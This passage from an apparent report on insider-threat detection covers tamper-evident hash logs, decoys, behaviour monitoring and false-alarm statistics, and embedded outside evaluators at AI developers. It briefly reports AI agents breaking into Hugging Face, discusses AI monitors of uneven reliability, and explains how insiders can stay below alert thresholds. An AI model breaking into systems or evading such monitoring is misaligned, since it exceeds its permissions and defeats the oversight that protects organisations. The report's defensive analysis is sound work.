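Here entry(i) is the i-th line of the log, h(i) is its code, and h(i−1) is the previous line's code. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the method for fingerprinting an AI model's files. The first line uses an agreed starting value, h(0).

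In this example, with invented codes, an administrator changes the second entry from "Lee copies payroll table" to "Lee opens help page":

| i | Entry | Original code | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Lee signs in | 4be1… | 4be1… |
| 2 | 09:04 Lee copies payroll table | 91d7… | c06a… |
| 3 | 09:10 Lee signs out | 2f38… | e51b… |

The third entry's text is the same as before, but its code changes because the calculation includes the second entry's code. Every later code changes too.

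This alone would not stop the administrator, who could recalculate all the codes and leave a consistent false log. The system therefore needs to send the latest code and its entry number to an outsider, for example every ten minutes. If the outsider holds "entry 3, 2f38…", the administrator cannot rewrite or delete anything up to entry 3 without producing a mismatch. He can still alter entries made since the system last sent a code.

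The code reveals almost nothing about the entries, so an agency could send it to a court or an outside auditor without sharing sensitive data. But a mismatch between the code and the log proves only that someone changed the log. To learn what it originally contained, the outsider needs a full copy stored where the administrator can't access it. A second copy in the same cloud environment, under the same administrator, adds little protection.

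The method also cannot detect events that the system never logged. If an administrator switches off logging at 2 a.m. and on again at 3 a.m., the chain of codes is still valid. One remedy is for the system to write an entry every minute even when nothing happens, so that a missing hour stands out. Another is to compare the log with a second record that someone else controls. If network equipment recorded 40 gigabytes leaving a database server at 2:30 a.m. and the server's log shows no session, one of the two records is wrong. At the labor board, Berulis became suspicious partly because data had left the network while records were missing. Network records would not help with the Treasury's "over the shoulder" access, where the viewer needed no connection.

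### Session recording, customer approval and decoys

A session recording preserves the screen or the typed commands, so an investigator can see how someone used an account as well as when. Few organisations could watch everything they recorded. If each of the 120 account holders worked for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would produce 30,000 hours of recordings. Even at four times normal speed, five reviewers would each have to watch for 1,500 hours a year. Watching a random 2% of sessions is feasible, but if ten sessions in the year were harmful, the reviewers would have only an 18% chance of seeing any of them. It is better to search the typed commands by computer and watch the sessions that look odd or are the subject of a tip.

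A customer-approval control prevents a supplier's engineer from entering the customer's system until the customer agrees. The engineer states the reason, the data involved and the time needed. If the customer approves, the system grants access and withdraws it when the time runs out. Microsoft sells such a feature called Customer Lockbox, and Google sells one called Access Approval. Microsoft's does not cover some emergencies or legal demands for data. This control protects the data better if the customer also holds the encryption keys, because the supplier then cannot read the data without the customer's help.

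The approver still sees only what the supplier chose to write. "Engineer needs two hours to repair storage fault" may be true, but it omits who else employs the engineer. A customer could require the request to include the engineer's employer, country and, for escorted work, the author of the commands. An auditor could then check some of those answers against payroll.

Decoy records can catch people who misuse authorized access. A decoy is a false record that nobody has a work reason to open, such as one for a pensioner who doesn't exist. Suppose an agency hides 20 decoys among 100,000 real records. Someone who copies the whole database will copy the decoys too, and someone who copies 5,000 records at random has about a 64% chance of copying at least one. A spy who looks up 50 particular people has about a 1% chance of opening one. Backup programs and search tools also open decoys, so the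 agency has to exempt those programs from the alert, but then a thief who controls the backup account wouldn't trigger it.

A decoy can also show where information went. An AI developer might put a false cloud password in a confidential design document. If someone tries the password from outside the company, the document or its contents have probably leaked. Investigators can try to trace the attempt from its network address, though people can disguise their addresses. Putting a different password in each employee's copy would show whose copy leaked. This is one of the few technical checks that can provide direct evidence about the outside party. It works only if very few people know about it, and an engineer who tries the password out of curiosity may look guilty.

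### What behaviour monitoring can detect

Behaviour monitoring flags people who act differently from how they acted in the past or from colleagues in similar jobs. Suppose a clerk opens an average of 40 records a day, with a standard deviation of 10. A day with 90 records is five standard deviations above her average and would raise an alert. If she took five extra records a day for an outsider, she would be only half a standard deviation above her average, and would have taken 1,250 records after 250 working days. If she had started on her first day, the extra records would already be included in her average.

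Such software is hard to test because organisations have few confirmed spies to test it on. Ted Senator, Henry Goldberg and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, used two months of monitoring data on about 5,500 employees, into which a separate team had inserted simulated malicious activity. With the best settings, the 50 most suspicious "user-days" (one person's activity on one day) contained 65 times as many malicious cases as a random 50 would have. Even with this large improvement, if one user-day in 5,000 were malicious, the top 50 would on average contain fewer than one real case.

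*Analyzing Data Granularity Levels for Insider Threat Detection Using Machine Learning* (Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood, 2020) tests a detection system on a dataset from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division that simulates a company's sign-ins, emails, web use and file copying. The system detected up to 85% of the malicious insiders and wrongly flagged 0.78% of the innocent staff. An employer should expect worse results, because real staff probably behave less predictably than simulated ones and real spies may try to look ordinary.

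Some overseers now use AI to read logs that are too long for people, and Anthropic plans to do the same. The early evidence on reliability is mixed at best. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, outside researchers investigated and left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of the agents used for the analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Delaney and colleagues ask developers who use AI to watch other AI systems to report what share of known bad behaviour the monitoring AI flags and how often it raises false alarms. Regulators could reasonably ask for the same two figures when a developer uses AI to watch its staff.

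Delaney and colleagues also recommend testing the defences with scenarios in which an insider works with a powerful outside party, such as an intelligence service. That party might advise the insider on how to stay below the alert threshold, a possibility that most test datasets leave out.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose five of an organisation's 5,000 staff act for outsiders, and a check detects 90% of those five but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, it will flag 4.5 of the five and about 50 innocent people, so only about one flag in 12 will be right.

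A second check on the people already flagged helps a great deal if it is independent. Suppose it detects 80% of those acting for outsiders and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent:

| Stage | Acting for outsiders | Innocent | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 5 | 4,995 | – |
| After the first check | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| After a second, independent check | 3.6 | 2.5 | 59% |
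| After a second check that makes the same mistakes | 3.6 | 30 | 11% |

The two checks are independent if an innocent person flagged by the first is no more likely than other innocent people to be flagged by the second. This is often untrue. If the first check looks for work at odd hours and the second for sign-ins from unusual places, an engineer who visits her parents in another time zone will be flagged by both. The table's last row assumes that the second check flags 60% of the innocent people flagged by the first, instead of 5%. That leaves 30 innocent people under suspicion, probably including many of the staff with family abroad.

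An employer can measure how often a second check repeats the first one's false alarms by running it on people whom the first check flagged and an investigation later cleared. The second check's error rate among all staff would be misleading here. Comparing a computer's alert with a different kind of evidence, such as a public company register, is more likely to give independent results than running two programs on the same log.

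Requiring both checks has a drawback too, because on average 1.4 of the five people now escape. An employer could instead investigate anyone whom either check flags. If the checks are independent, that would catch 4.9 of the five but flag nearly 300 innocent people. It would catch fewer if spies careful enough to fool one check tend to fool the other.

False alarms add up when a check is repeated. A check that wrongly flags a random 1% of staff each month will flag about 570 innocent people at least once in a year. A flag should therefore lead to a quiet review of existing records rather than an accusation or a suspension. Nobody also knows in advance that there are five people to find. If there are none, the two independent checks will still leave two or three people under suspicion.

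### Foreign owners, investors and outside interests

The outside party may have a legal relationship with the organisation, such as a shareholding or a contract. The United States has formal rules for finding some of these relationships.

A contractor that wants a clearance for classified work must declare foreign ownership, control or influence. On the form, it must state, for example, whether foreigners own 5% or more of its shares, whether any directors are foreign, and whether it earns 5% or more of its revenue from a single foreign source. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then decides what protections the contractor needs. Under a special security agreement, a foreign owner may keep a seat on the board, while cleared American directors oversee the classified work. Under a stricter proxy agreement, the owner hands most of its voting power to government-approved, cleared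 Americans.

These rules cover who can direct a company, so they can miss who works for it. Microsoft is an American company, and its ownership would not have revealed the engineers in China. The rules also rely on answers from the contractor, which may not know who is behind an investment fund that owns 4% of it.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, led by the Treasury, reviews foreign takeovers for risks to national security. A 2018 law also lets it review some smaller investments in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It may review such an investment if the deal gives the investor a board seat or access to technical information that isn't public. The committee can approve a deal on conditions, such as limits on what the investor may see, and can require an outside monitor to check compliance. The company usually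 pays the monitor, but the government approves the monitor and receives its reports.

The committee can penalise companies that breach such agreements. In 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is German. The company had breached a 2018 agreement by failing to prevent some unauthorised access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021 and failing to report all of it promptly. But the committee can act only when there is an investment to review, so it has no role when a foreign start-up recruits an American company's engineer, as Rongshu recruited Ding, without investing in the company.

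Conflict-of-interest declarations cover individuals. Senior US officials must report their assets, income and outside posts every year, and the public can read the reports. Private employers can ask for similar information, though staff may lie, as Ding did to Google's investigator. The questions can also be too narrow. A form about money and posts might not have revealed the Social Security employee's signed agreement with an advocacy group if he was neither paid nor given a title.

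A declaration of outside interests is most useful when someone acts on it. For *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker and colleagues, the research organisation RAND gave independent reviewers the full list of the authors' business interests and asked them to look for recommendations that those interests might have influenced. Similarly, if an engineer declares that he advises another company, an AI developer could ask someone to check whether his document searches relate to his job or to that company.

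| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on foreign ownership of cleared contractors | Foreign owners, directors, lenders and large customers | Foreign staff of an American-owned firm, concealed owners, domestic outsiders |
| Foreign-investment review with a monitor | Rights that an investor would gain, and breaches of agreed limits | Recruitment, ordinary supply contracts, investments outside its powers |
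| Staff declarations | Jobs, shares and roles that people admit to | Lies, informal favours, pressure on relatives |

### Who audits the auditor

Any outsider who carries out these checks also gains privileged access. AI developers began to face this problem after 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman promised "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month, six technology companies made a voluntary pledge at the White House to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

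Anthropic moved first. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ widely:

| Evaluator and developer | Scale | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware and office space | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
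| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to and can withhold some information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, of alignment and monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
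| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

The Anthropic rows come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The OpenAI rows draw on Mother Jones, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

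OpenAI's pilot falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships and that assessors may ask to meet other staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. Both points seem right, since OpenAI had no legal duty to let anyone in.

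The limits on conversations matter most for a search for hidden access, because several of the cases came to light because someone spoke up. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An engineer who suspected her own manager of working for an outsider might therefore not contact Apollo. OpenAI also dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

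### Who controls what evaluators publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports. Under the terms announced ten days later, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them.

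In a separate project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its broad conclusions about how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details would help others go faster. He added that the project had begun well before the September pledge.

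A company could make an even stronger case for redacting a report on a suspected spy, since publication might warn the spy, or harm an innocent person if the suspicion is wrong. The evaluator would then need to be able to give the unredacted report to a body with legal powers, such as a regulator or the FBI. Delaney and colleagues propose a confidential annex for developers' own reports, which could also include evaluators' findings.

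### Money, rivals and the evaluators' own security

Under Anthropic's update, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is far too large to depend on one client, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

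Non-profits can avoid part of this conflict by raising their own money. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. Donors may have interests too, so an evaluator should name its donors and disclose whether they hold shares in AI companies.

AI developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, a position somewhat like the one Mercor held as a shared supplier. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

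Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included barring evaluators from working at two developers at once and having the developer's staff observe them. The first measure is sensible if it applies to individuals, because METR can assign different people to each company. Observation is more troublesome because, although it would make theft harder, it would also show the developer whom the evaluators were questioning and about what. METR has asked for private interviews with staff. A better compromise might be to record the evaluators' computer sessions in a tamper-evident log, with a copy held by someone other than the developer, and leave the interviews unobserved.

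None of the published plans describes a search for staff or suppliers acting for an outside party. Apollo will investigate whether AI models try to undermine the controls on them, and Transluce will examine how OpenAI tests its models' behaviour. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest, because METR has broad access and its findings may cover the company's practices and incidents, but the announced purpose is to assess risks from AI.

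If a developer asked an evaluator to look for hidden access, planted cases would show how well it does this. Suppose a government body and the head of security secretly create ten unlisted privileged accounts and the evaluator finds seven. The best estimate of the evaluator's detection rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. A volunteer on the staff could also set up an undeclared company under her own name, to test whether the evaluator checks employees' declarations against public registers.
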